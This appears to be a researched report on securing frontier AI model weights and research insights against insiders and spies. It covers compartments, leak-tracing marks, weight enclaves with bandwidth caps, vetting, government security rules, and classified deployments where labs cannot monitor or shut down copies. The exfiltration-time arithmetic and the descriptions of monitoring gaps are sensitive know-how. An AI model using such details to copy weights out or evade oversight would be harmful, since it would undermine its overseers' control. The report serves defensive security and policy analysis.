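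At ISL5, ALPINE and SUMMIT staff work in separate shielded facilities, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. Nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments at a time, and the compartments buy equipment through different suppliers so that one tampered shipment can't compromise them all. An attacker who wants both teams' secrets has to run a separate operation against each.

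The rule on staff would have applied to Fuchs, who learned about enrichment in New York and then about the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. ISL5 treats such a transfer as a rare event that needs a formal review and possibly a cooling-off period. A review might still have approved his move, since he had clearance and the laboratory needed his skills. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that this makes it particularly difficult to confine them to one compartment.

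### Permanent logs, marked copies and deliberate errors

ISL4 adds several measures that help investigators after a leak. One is to store security logs and access records on physically write-once media. This prevents anyone from overwriting an entry, whereas a hash chain only reveals that an entry was edited. Neither method covers events that the system never logged, though a gap in the record may look suspicious to someone who checks it.

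Fingerprinting gives each person or team a slightly different copy of a sensitive document. Suppose a summary has ten places where either of two wordings would do. By varying the combination, the lab can produce 2^10 = 1,024 distinct copies and record who received each one. If an excerpt containing all ten places appears on a competitor's server, the lab can identify the copy it came from. An excerpt containing only three of them would match 128 of the 1,024 copies. A leaker who paraphrases the text removes this kind of mark.

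A canary trap instead makes the copies differ in substance. The lab might give one team a recipe with a slightly wrong setting and then watch for that setting elsewhere. If Dr. Chen's summary lists the best share of computer code in the data mix as 18.3%, and every other copy lists 18.6%, a competitor's slide with 18.3% points to her copy even if someone retyped the rest. Some of the lab's own researchers are then working with a false number, so the error has to be too small to spoil their experiments.

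Fingerprints and canaries work only if the lab sees the stolen material. A foreign lab that uses the stolen recipe to train its next model may never publish anything that shows the mark. A mark also identifies only which copy leaked, so if a thief used Dr. Chen's account, the evidence will first implicate Dr. Chen.

A less technical ISL4 measure is to make staff with wide privileges take time off or rotate to other duties. A colleague who covers their job may then notice something odd. At the NSA, another administrator noticed that Snowden's drive was overfull but accepted his explanation. Someone who had done Snowden's job for two weeks might have known enough to doubt it.

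### What the levels rest on

The evidence behind the insight levels is mostly expert opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten more contributed to asynchronously. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack was and how well each defence worked. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, reviewed published cases, and later collected comments on a draft.

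They then compared the perceived strength of the attackers with that of the defences and adjusted levels that looked too weak or too strong. Both assessments came from expert judgement. Nobody tested, for example, how often a hired team of attackers could get from SUMMIT to ALPINE at ISL3 and how often at ISL4. The levels are best read as informed estimates of what a lab would need, and the team warns against using them as a compliance checklist.

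The ratings are also hard to interpret. One chapter describes yes-or-no judgements that the team later converted into a five-point scale, while another describes ratings from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). If the experts only answered yes or no, a high score means that many of them thought an attack was feasible, not that they thought it was easy. The full scores might settle this, but the appendix that should contain them has the Dr. Chen scenarios instead.

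The experts agreed that compartments were essential for protecting insights and that insiders and human intelligence operations were primary risks. They also broadly agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, but disagreed about physical protection at higher levels. Some participants with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing or shielding against electromagnetic leaks was worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered such measures essential against a state.

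They disagreed more sharply about productivity. Neither side generally denied that the threat was real or that strict security would slow research and strain a lab's culture. They differed on whether the protection justified these drawbacks for a particular lab. General Groves had even claimed that compartments made his project more efficient.

The study offers little evidence about who is right. Only one of its 20 participants had AI research listed as an area of expertise, while four each had security engineering and security leadership. Security specialists can judge whether a control would stop a thief, but working researchers are better placed to say how much their work suffers when they wait two days for a summary or never hear about a neighbouring team's failed experiment. Nobody measured those effects either. A lab could start by recording how long requests like Dr. Chen's take and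 how often someone has to make a second request because the first summary left out something important.

### Weight enclaves and the bandwidth cap

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out in more detail how to meet RAND's top security level for model weights. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026, adds AI-specific instructions to the US standards institute's security catalogue. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

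In this design, the lab runs its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Machines that need direct access to the weights are kept in smaller isolated areas of that network, called weight enclaves. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They develop it elsewhere, and it can enter only after it has been tested and given a cryptographic signature, which the machines check. Experiments that an AI model designs and runs take place in confined environments outside the enclave.

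Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to work even if the lab fails to notice a theft. They leave the exact figure open, but at a hypothetical cap of one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about 185 days, even if the thief had the whole connection, compared with about 27 minutes over an ordinary ten-gigabit connection.

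The cap also limits legitimate use. At roughly four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 300 copies of the model each writing 100 tokens a second. A lab that wanted to run 3,000 copies for automated research would need ten times the bandwidth. Stealing the weights would then take under three weeks, or under five days if the thief could first compress each weight from 16 bits to four.

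Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to ease this conflict, such as processing results inside the enclave and removing the text a model writes to itself before it answers. Their approach assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and they say a lab needs other controls if it isn't. A 50-kilobyte recipe would cross the same connection in less than half a second, so to protect insights the lab has to rely on the isolation of the wider network and on its staff.

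Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. If a transfer exceeds the cap, staff must carry it on encrypted physical media. This is a serious problem for a lab that wants to train one model across several sites, because the machines normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The draft suggests that sites could exchange updates once a day by courier, but it describes this idea as speculative and invites better ones.

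Weights also need protection from the computer that runs them. An AI chip has to hold them unencrypted while it calculates, and on a conventional machine someone with full control of the host may be able to read them from memory. The draft therefore requires chips that receive encrypted data, decrypt it internally and block the host from reading the result. This would prevent an administrator in Snowden's position from reading the weights, even on a machine he maintained. Current chips don't fully meet the requirement. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, part of the protection still depends on the host's main processor, and the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks.

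All outside training data first goes to a separate staging area, where software looks for poisoned or manipulated material and people review what it flags. The lab records which version of the detection software checked which data, so it can rescan the data when the software improves. These records give training data its own audit trail, which would be useful in a case like DeepSeek R1's. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current detector is reliable against sophisticated attackers.

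### Staff levels, second signatures and logging

The standard gives every position in the lab a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Screening, monitoring and obligations increase with the level. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 and above must also give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 face restrictions after they leave the company. The lab repeats its background checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

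Sensitive operations on weights need approval from two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian. The draft suggests enforcing this cryptographically, for instance by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorized people must also be present in rooms where staff can access protected information. Anyone below SenL-5 needs an escort there, including SenL-4 staff and outside technicians, and the lab logs what visitors do.

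These levels apply to staff positions, and the draft has no matching five-step scale for assets. A lab decides which models are dangerous or valuable enough to count as "covered" and puts those in the enclaves. For documents and other forms of insight, ISL3 comes closer to a graded system, with labels such as internal, restricted and highly restricted.

Vetting by private companies may be too weak. A company can give applicants a form modelled on the government's security clearance questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues think labs may need government help, and they see dual authorization as partial protection against someone who gets through the screening.

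The draft has little on audit trails. It calls for tamper-evident logs of the checks that chips are running approved code, an account of the data leaving each enclave, and monitoring that gets closer as staff levels rise. It has no section on audit and doesn't specify which reads and copies of weights the lab must record, how long it must keep the records, or who reviews them. The complete standard is meant to build on existing government baselines, which do contain audit rules. Until then, a lab that followed only version 0.1 could build a very strong enclave but would still have to decide what its logs should contain.

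There is a similar gap in accreditation, which the draft assigns to the lab's own chief security officer or site manager rather than a government official. The draft lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance. The NSA's record suggests caution, since the agency reported repairs as complete that outside inspectors later found unfinished.

### How far labs have got

Published estimates of where labs stand are vague. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many developers probably either had the ISL1 and ISL2 measures already or should want them. Their Dr. Chen scenarios suggest slightly weaker security, since they label ISL1, a level at which any employee can still open any team's repository, "Current Best Practice". They describe ISL3 as within the range of what security-conscious defence contractors already maintain, and expect labs that want ISL4 or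 ISL5 to need help from the national security community.

The SL5 Task Force wants labs to have, by 2028 or 2029, the buildings, chips and vetted staff they would need to switch to SL5 protection for weights within six months of deciding to. Chips have the tightest schedule because manufacturers have to design in the security features before production begins, and labs can't add them to hardware they have already bought.

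## What a government contract requires, and why labs start early

RAND's levels and the SL5 draft are voluntary guidance, but a lab that sells to the US government is bound by the security rules in its contracts. Those rules depend on how sensitive the government's data is and what kind of system holds it. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Defense Contracting* explains that AI has no procurement category of its own. The ordinary defence rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and supply chains apply to it.

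### Six controls from the NIST catalogue

Most of these rules draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. It contains more than a thousand controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control), sorted into 20 families. Federal agencies choose a low, moderate or high baseline for each system, based on how much damage a breach would do. Companies that run a system for an agency have to meet the baseline chosen for that system.

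Six controls from the access-control (AC) and audit (AU) families match measures in the invented lab with the ALPINE and SUMMIT compartments.

| Control | Requirement | Example in the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow | Enforce approved rules on where information may move, within a system and between systems | Software blocks the paste of the ALPINE recipe into a company-wide channel |
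| AC-5, separation of duties | Identify duties that need different people and set permissions to match | Whoever requests an export of the weights cannot also grant it |
| AC-6, least privilege | Give people and software only the access their tasks need | An engineer can run the model but not copy the file |
| AU-3, content of records | Record the six facts described earlier | The log shows who copied recipe-v9, when and to where |
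| AU-6, review of records | Review the logs at set intervals, report findings, and adjust the review as risks change | An analyst goes through the week's copies of ALPINE files |
| AU-9, protection of records | Guard logs and logging tools against unauthorized access, change and deletion | The storage administrator cannot edit the record of his own copying |

NIST leaves many details to the organization, including how often someone must review the logs under AU-6. FedRAMP, the approval programme for cloud services, requires a review at least weekly. Weekly reviews might have exposed Teixeira, who opened intelligence unrelated to his job for more than a year. But they could be too slow to stop someone from stealing a weight file, which could be abroad within days of being copied.

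The baselines also omit some measures that the NSA's experience suggests are important. The catalogue lists two-party authorization and write-once storage for logs as enhancements, but none of the three standard baselines includes either. A lab could therefore meet the high baseline without the two-person rule that the House Intelligence Committee wanted after Snowden. The high baseline does require cryptographic protection of the logs and a copy on a separate system, which together would address the weakness of a hash chain that the user can rewrite.

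### Sensitive data on a supplier's own network

Defence suppliers often receive controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that a law or policy requires them to protect. Common examples include technical drawings and maintenance records. SP 800-171, a shorter NIST publication, adapts the moderate baseline for companies that hold such data on their own networks. Defence contracts still rely on its second revision, which has 110 requirements, including versions of most of the controls in the table. Suppliers also have 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects the data or the system holding it.

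For years, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks, and the Department of Defense began phasing it into contracts in November 2025. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, which the company assesses itself. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and the contract determines whether the company or an outside assessor checks compliance. Level 3 adds 24 more, and government assessors check compliance.

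A lab that offers its model as a cloud service usually needs FedRAMP authorization. For military customers, the Department of Defense adds its own impact levels (ILs). IL2 is for public and less critical information, IL4 for controlled unclassified information (CUI), IL5 for more sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems, and IL6 for information classified up to Secret. Top Secret systems follow separate rules, mainly those of the intelligence agencies.

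A lab can avoid much of this work by selling through a cloud company that already has the approvals. The cloud company runs the accredited system, and the lab supplies the model. This is quick, but an assessor may never examine the lab's own network.

### Classified work

Companies that handle classified information must follow 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rule for industrial security. They first need a facility clearance, the government's decision that a company may access classified information at a given level. The senior manager, the facility security officer and the official in charge of the insider-threat programme need personal clearances at the same level. Even with a clearance, employees may see only the classified information they need for their work.

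The company must also disclose foreign ownership, control or influence, such as large foreign shareholders, foreign directors and debts to foreign lenders. If the government sees a risk, it can require remedies. One of the mildest is a board resolution that excludes a minor foreign shareholder from classified matters. One of the strictest is a proxy agreement, under which government-approved US citizens run the company and the foreign owner gives up most of its control. Labs that raise money from foreign sovereign funds have reason to check these rules before signing an investment agreement.

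The insider-threat programme applies the main duties of Executive Order 13587 to private companies, including naming a senior official, training staff and monitoring classified systems. The official must also report possible insider threats to the government. Each classified system needs accreditation before anyone uses it for classified work.

A few duties extend to the whole company. One is to tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of the company's locations. A cleared lab that discovered a spy on its research team would have to report it even if the spy had never had access to classified documents. But nothing in Part 117 requires the lab to compartmentalize that team's work.

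### A compliant enclave beside an open research cluster

Suppose the invented lab wins a contract to help a defence agency plan aircraft maintenance. The agency hands over 200 gigabytes of repair records, which are CUI. The lab sets up an isolated government enclave, copies the model's weights into it, and lets ten engineers read them there. Software enforces the access list, someone reviews the logs every week, and the outside assessor finds that the enclave meets all 110 requirements.

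CMMC lets the lab draw the boundary this way. The assessment covers machines that store, process or transmit CUI, and machines that protect them. Equipment that does neither is out of scope if the lab has physically or logically separated it from those machines. The ALPINE servers never hold a repair record, so the assessor doesn't examine them. The better the two networks are separated, the clearer it is that the research cluster is outside the assessment.

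In the research cluster, 50 other employees can read the same weight file, and hundreds can read the recipe in a shared channel. If one of the 50 copies the weights to a personal drive, the lab's certificate remains valid, and the lab has no duty to report the theft under the 72-hour rule because the theft has not affected the agency's data or the enclave.

By Nevo's arithmetic, the 50 people who can read the weights in the research cluster already create a 64% chance of a leak. If the ten people with access in the enclave were each just as likely to leak the weights, the chance would rise to 70% (1 − 0.98^60). Perfect controls in the enclave would only bring it back down to 64%.

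This boundary makes sense for the agency, which is paying to protect its own records. The research side may also benefit. If both networks use the same login service, that service protects CUI and comes into scope, and the security team may reuse its procedures elsewhere. But a CMMC certificate or a FedRAMP authorization is evidence about only one system, and a journalist or investor who applies it to the lab's most valuable files will be misled.

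### Section 1513 and the missing framework

In December 2025 Congress passed a law that could apply to the research cluster. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems the department acquires, and to make suppliers follow it. The framework has to cover insider threats, theft, tampering, poisoned data and continuous monitoring, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The strictest tier, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

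The law's definition of what suppliers must protect covers an acquired system's source code, weights, training data and evaluation software, and "details of any methods and algorithms" behind it. On a broad reading, the law covers the ALPINE recipe as soon as the department buys a model that the lab trained with it, wherever the lab keeps the recipe. On a narrow reading, suppliers have to protect only what they develop or host for the department.

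Other parts of the section may favour the narrow reading. The requirements must be narrowly tailored where practicable, and the Secretary must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. On either reading, the definition seems to exclude a model that is still in training and that the department has not acquired, even though such a model might be the most attractive target for espionage.

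Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It requires only an update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment. By early October there was no public sign of the framework, the update or a contract clause based on them. The update may well exist, since the law doesn't require the Secretary to publish it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) describes a companion provision that sets the same 180-day limit for a policy on the security of the department's own AI systems.

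*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says section 1513 directs the department to build the framework into its procurement regulations and CMMC. The section itself is slightly more flexible, because it lets the Secretary amend the regulations "or take other similar action" and requires extending existing frameworks such as CMMC only as far as feasible.

The department can write AI contract terms when it chooses to. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes standard clauses, issued in autumn 2026, on the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. Suppliers have 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output. The clauses implement a December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, issued the same month Congress enacted section 1513.

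Several bills would require companies to report how they secure model weights. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes one that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 29 September. It would apply to companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in defence AI contracts and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to report their personnel vetting, access controls and protections against weight theft, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of any incident that poses an acute national security risk.

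According to Senator Gillibrand's office, an earlier bill would also set a 72-hour limit for reporting stolen weights. MeriTalk reported on a third bill, which would have the NSA write guidance on vetting, network access controls and counterintelligence for advanced AI. None of these bills was law in early October 2026. The senators' proposal for reports on access controls is weak evidence that section 1513 hasn't already produced such reports, since they would have had less reason to propose them if it had.

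### The presidential documents of 2026

For the labs' own models, the administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, created no licensing requirement but told agencies to design a framework for access to "covered frontier models". The NSA's director designates these models based on their cyber capabilities. Under the framework, developers could let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Cybersecurity, insider-risk and nondisclosure requirements would apply to that access, and seem meant to protect the lab's model while the government is using it.

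The administration has kept the resulting framework private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies met officials at the White House in early August. A month later, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI and its allies, called on the President to release the framework. Outsiders can't yet check whether the framework's insider-risk terms involve anything like access lists or audit trails.

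The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, offers more direct help. It gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint exercises and the kind of technical support that defence manufacturers receive. The agencies had the same deadline to draw up baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies themselves.

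NSPM-11 also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) predicts that such policies will become contract requirements. A lab that accepts this clause may have to give up some control over the customer's copy of the model, which would make it harder to monitor who can access that copy.

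On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers are internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the layers cover cybersecurity, threats, unauthorized access to technical systems and independent testing, which could suggest that the accord deals with intruders and spies.

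However, the accord's wording, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), concerns what a model might do to other people's systems. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' cybersecurity capabilities and must ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Its four layers contain no commitment to protect weights from theft, limit who can read them or log staff access, although an outside auditor could decide to look at those things too.

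The accord isn't legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026), although its text doesn't rule out later laws. Trump also issued an executive order that day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The provisions that Business Standard and Hürriyet Daily News describe are about terminology. Agencies are to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" where the law permits, and the government is to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

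### What Europe and California require

The European Union's AI Act covers the research cluster more directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whoever their customers are. They can show compliance by following the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

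Under the code, each signatory specifies which attackers its security should stop, including insiders. For unreleased weights, the code lists specific measures:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- access only for explicitly authorized people and software, with an audit at least every six months
- encryption in storage and in transit
- background checks on staff who have or might obtain access
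- checks of training data for signs of tampering

A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. These duties apply wherever the weights are stored, so the hypothetical lab would have to register the copy in the research cluster and justify read access for each of the 50 people who have it. The code contains few protections for algorithmic insights. It also exempts models that are less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

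California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but doesn't set a minimum level of security. Its fullest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

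The law counts unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it to speed up its own research, the lab would not have to report the theft to the state under this part of the definition.

### Reasons to prepare for a government customer

People in the field often claim that labs adopt compartmentalization and audit trails early because they want government customers, and there are good reasons why they might.

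The most straightforward reason to start early is that a company without the CMMC level a solicitation requires can't win the contract, however good its model is. This gives a lab a reason to build a compliant enclave, but not to change anything in its research cluster.

Labs also start early because secure facilities take years to build, and the SL5 draft's emphasis on buildings and chips reflects this. A lab that waits for a large classified contract before building may have nowhere to do the work. However, a company can't apply for a facility clearance on its own. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show a need. Before it has a sponsor, a lab can prepare by designing suitable rooms, resolving foreign ownership issues and hiring people who already hold clearances.

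Adding controls later is also expensive, and sometimes impossible. A new logging system has no records from before it was installed, and finding every existing copy of a weight file is much harder than limiting copies from the start. The NSA had similar trouble after it lost its list of administrators.

Government contacts may also warn a lab about spies. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, former officials argued that US agencies were doing too little to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the counterintelligence effort had "lagged way behind". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that the White House has told agencies to help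 protect AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology.

In separate testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith complained that Washington too often recognizes a company's importance only after it wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion. He wants agencies to offer threat intelligence and insider-threat guidance earlier, and to reserve stronger obligations for companies that receive classified information or sensitive contracts. If he is right about current practice, a lab with a government customer is more likely to hear that someone is targeting it. But the witnesses were arguing for more government action, and they offered no evidence that such a warning had changed a lab's controls.

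### Rival explanations and the dates

Labs have strong reasons to use compartments and logs even if they never sell to a government. Their methods are very valuable to competitors, and US trade-secret law protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. An access list and a record of who opened a file can therefore help a lab win a trade-secret case.

Some labs have safety policies that tie security to what a model can do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stronger protection of weights once a model passed certain capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, took a similar approach, and neither policy made the protection depend on who was buying the model.

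Labs also tighten security after losses. After hackers in China stole intellectual property from Google in 2009, the company rebuilt its internal access system so that being on the company network no longer gave an employee any extra access. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up its efforts to tighten internal security after DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI accused it of building by improper copying.

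The dates allow a rough test. The dates for the Pentagon's 2026 agreements come from The Vanguard USA and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), and most of the others come from company announcements.

| Lab | Security announcements | Government work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2024: proposes six security measures for AI infrastructure. June 2024: describes the protections on its research systems | June 2023: Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to US agencies. January 2024: OpenAI drops its blanket ban on military use. June 2025: Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. May 2026: agreement for classified networks |
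| Anthropic | July 2023: calls for two-party control in AI development. September 2023: first Responsible Scaling Policy. May 2025: activates stronger security for weights | June 2024: offers its models to US intelligence agencies. July 2025: Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. May 2026: left out of the classified-network agreements |
| Google | January 2010: discloses the theft by hackers in China. June 2023: Secure AI Framework. May 2024: Frontier Safety Framework | 2017: begins work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage. December 2022: share of a Pentagon cloud contract. July 2025: Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. May 2026: agreement for classified networks |

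Anthropic announced its main security commitments at least nine months before it offered models to intelligence agencies. Google did military work long before it published a framework for securing AI models, but its broader security changes followed a breach. OpenAI described its research protections a year after Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models to agencies and a year before OpenAI's own Pentagon contract.

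A lab that hoped for a contract would also improve its security first, so the sequence doesn't show why a lab acted early. Anthropic even suggested in a July 2023 post that governments make secure-development standards a procurement requirement. Announcement dates are also a poor guide to when controls took effect, since a company can introduce a control long before announcing it, or publish a plan and carry it out late.

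What the controls protect is better evidence of why labs start early. Until section 1513, the main procurement rules gave a lab almost no reason to restrict access to weights on its research network, yet Anthropic and Google had both published plans for protecting weights by May 2024. Commercial secrecy and safety policy explain those plans better than government contracts do. Contracts better explain separate government enclaves, cleared staff and FedRAMP authorizations, which a lab without government customers would have little reason to pay for.

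Government customers may matter more from now on. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts. If the department turns section 1513 into contract clauses, a lab could for the first time lose defence work over its research cluster.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use offers a partial test in the meantime. If Anthropic relaxed its controls on weights after being left out of the May 2026 agreements, that would support the customer explanation. If it kept them, that would support the other explanations only slightly, because Anthropic may want the Pentagon's business back.

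## Model weights and training data on classified networks

A lab that sells to a defence or intelligence agency often has to run its model on the agency's classified networks. These networks are closed to the public internet, so the lab can't serve the agency from its ordinary data centres, and someone has to bring a copy of the weights inside.

Once a lab's model is deployed on an agency's classified network, the agency wants to keep the lab's staff from reading its prompts and documents, and the lab wants to keep the agency's staff, and the contractors who run the agency's computers, from copying the weights. How well the deployment protects either side depends on who holds the weights, who can log in, who keeps the logs, and whether the lab can read those logs.

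### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) names Microsoft as the company's partner in the deployment and promises a selective review of what the laboratories use the model for, with advice from OpenAI researchers who hold clearances.

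An OpenAI representative brought the weights of the chosen model, o3, to New Mexico that May in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Vox reported this in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), which van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong. The SL5 draft similarly recommends that staff carry encrypted media when a transfer is too large for an enclave's capped connection.

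Venado moved to a classified network in August, which cut off several research projects that had been using it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced at the end of that month that o3 was running there for national security work, including studies of how plutonium ages.

The weights are therefore on a government computer at Los Alamos, which a contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the Department of Energy. In their announcements, neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos said who can read the weight file, who keeps the logs, or whether OpenAI's cleared researchers may see them. Unless OpenAI added protections it hasn't described, Venado's administrators can probably copy the file, much as Snowden could from the servers he maintained.

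Getting the weights back would be harder than delivering them, because storage that has been connected to a classified machine normally counts as classified too. OpenAI couldn't simply collect its drives when the contract ended.

### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a group of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used them through Anthropic's partners since March 2025.

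The best public account of who controls these models comes from a lawsuit. The department wanted Anthropic to permit every lawful use. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and in early 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the designation was unlawful.

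According to the order, Anthropic gives the model to the department or a prime contractor and has no further role in the deployment. It can't access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the prompts. Software on Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the software can't block anything. The bans on the two uses were therefore only contract terms, and Anthropic had no log to show whether the department complied.

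This evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the government didn't rebut it, and the government's argument changed. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its true concern. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had also told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch".

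The lab's lack of access also makes it hard to confirm that its weights have been deleted when a deployment ends. In March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic would have had to take the department's word that no copy of the weights remained.

A lab can still learn through people what its software can't show it. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. *NSA using Claude Mythos for ‘offensive cyber operations,’ report claims* (NewMaxx, 2026) reposted a headline about half a dozen Anthropic engineers embedded at the NSA. That report is unconfirmed, but an engineer inside an agency might see prompts that never reach the company.

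Anthropic has far more control over a model when it runs the servers itself. *Too hot to handle* (Blaze News, 2026) reports that the government restricted foreign nationals' access to the company's latest models in June 2026, and that Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. Anthropic could not have disabled a copy of Claude Gov on a classified network in the same way.

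### Accredited clouds and the agreements of 2026

Many government customers reach a lab's model through a cloud company that already has accreditation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes the usual division of control in the documentation for Bedrock, its service for renting models. AWS keeps a copy of each developer's model in accounts that only AWS staff operate. The developer can't enter those accounts or read the logs, prompts or answers. Customers can turn on logging to save records of prompts in their own storage.

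Anthropic's evidence about Claude Gov fits this pattern, although AWS's general documentation doesn't establish how its classified regions work. If those regions work as the documentation describes, the lab can't read the agency's prompts and depends on the cloud company's administrators to protect its weights.

OpenAI negotiated a more active role in its agreement with the Pentagon, according to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement covers only models in the cloud, not copies on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it, including classifiers (programs that sort requests or answers into allowed and forbidden ones). OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

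OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that the department respects its limits. That requires someone at OpenAI to see at least some of the classifiers' results. The company hasn't said whether those people see whole prompts or only counts of blocked requests, or whether they may discuss the records with colleagues who lack clearance. It also hasn't said who stores the records or who holds the weights.

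The updates could also cause friction, because a stricter classifier that starts refusing an analyst's requests might count as a material change that needs government approval under NSPM-11.

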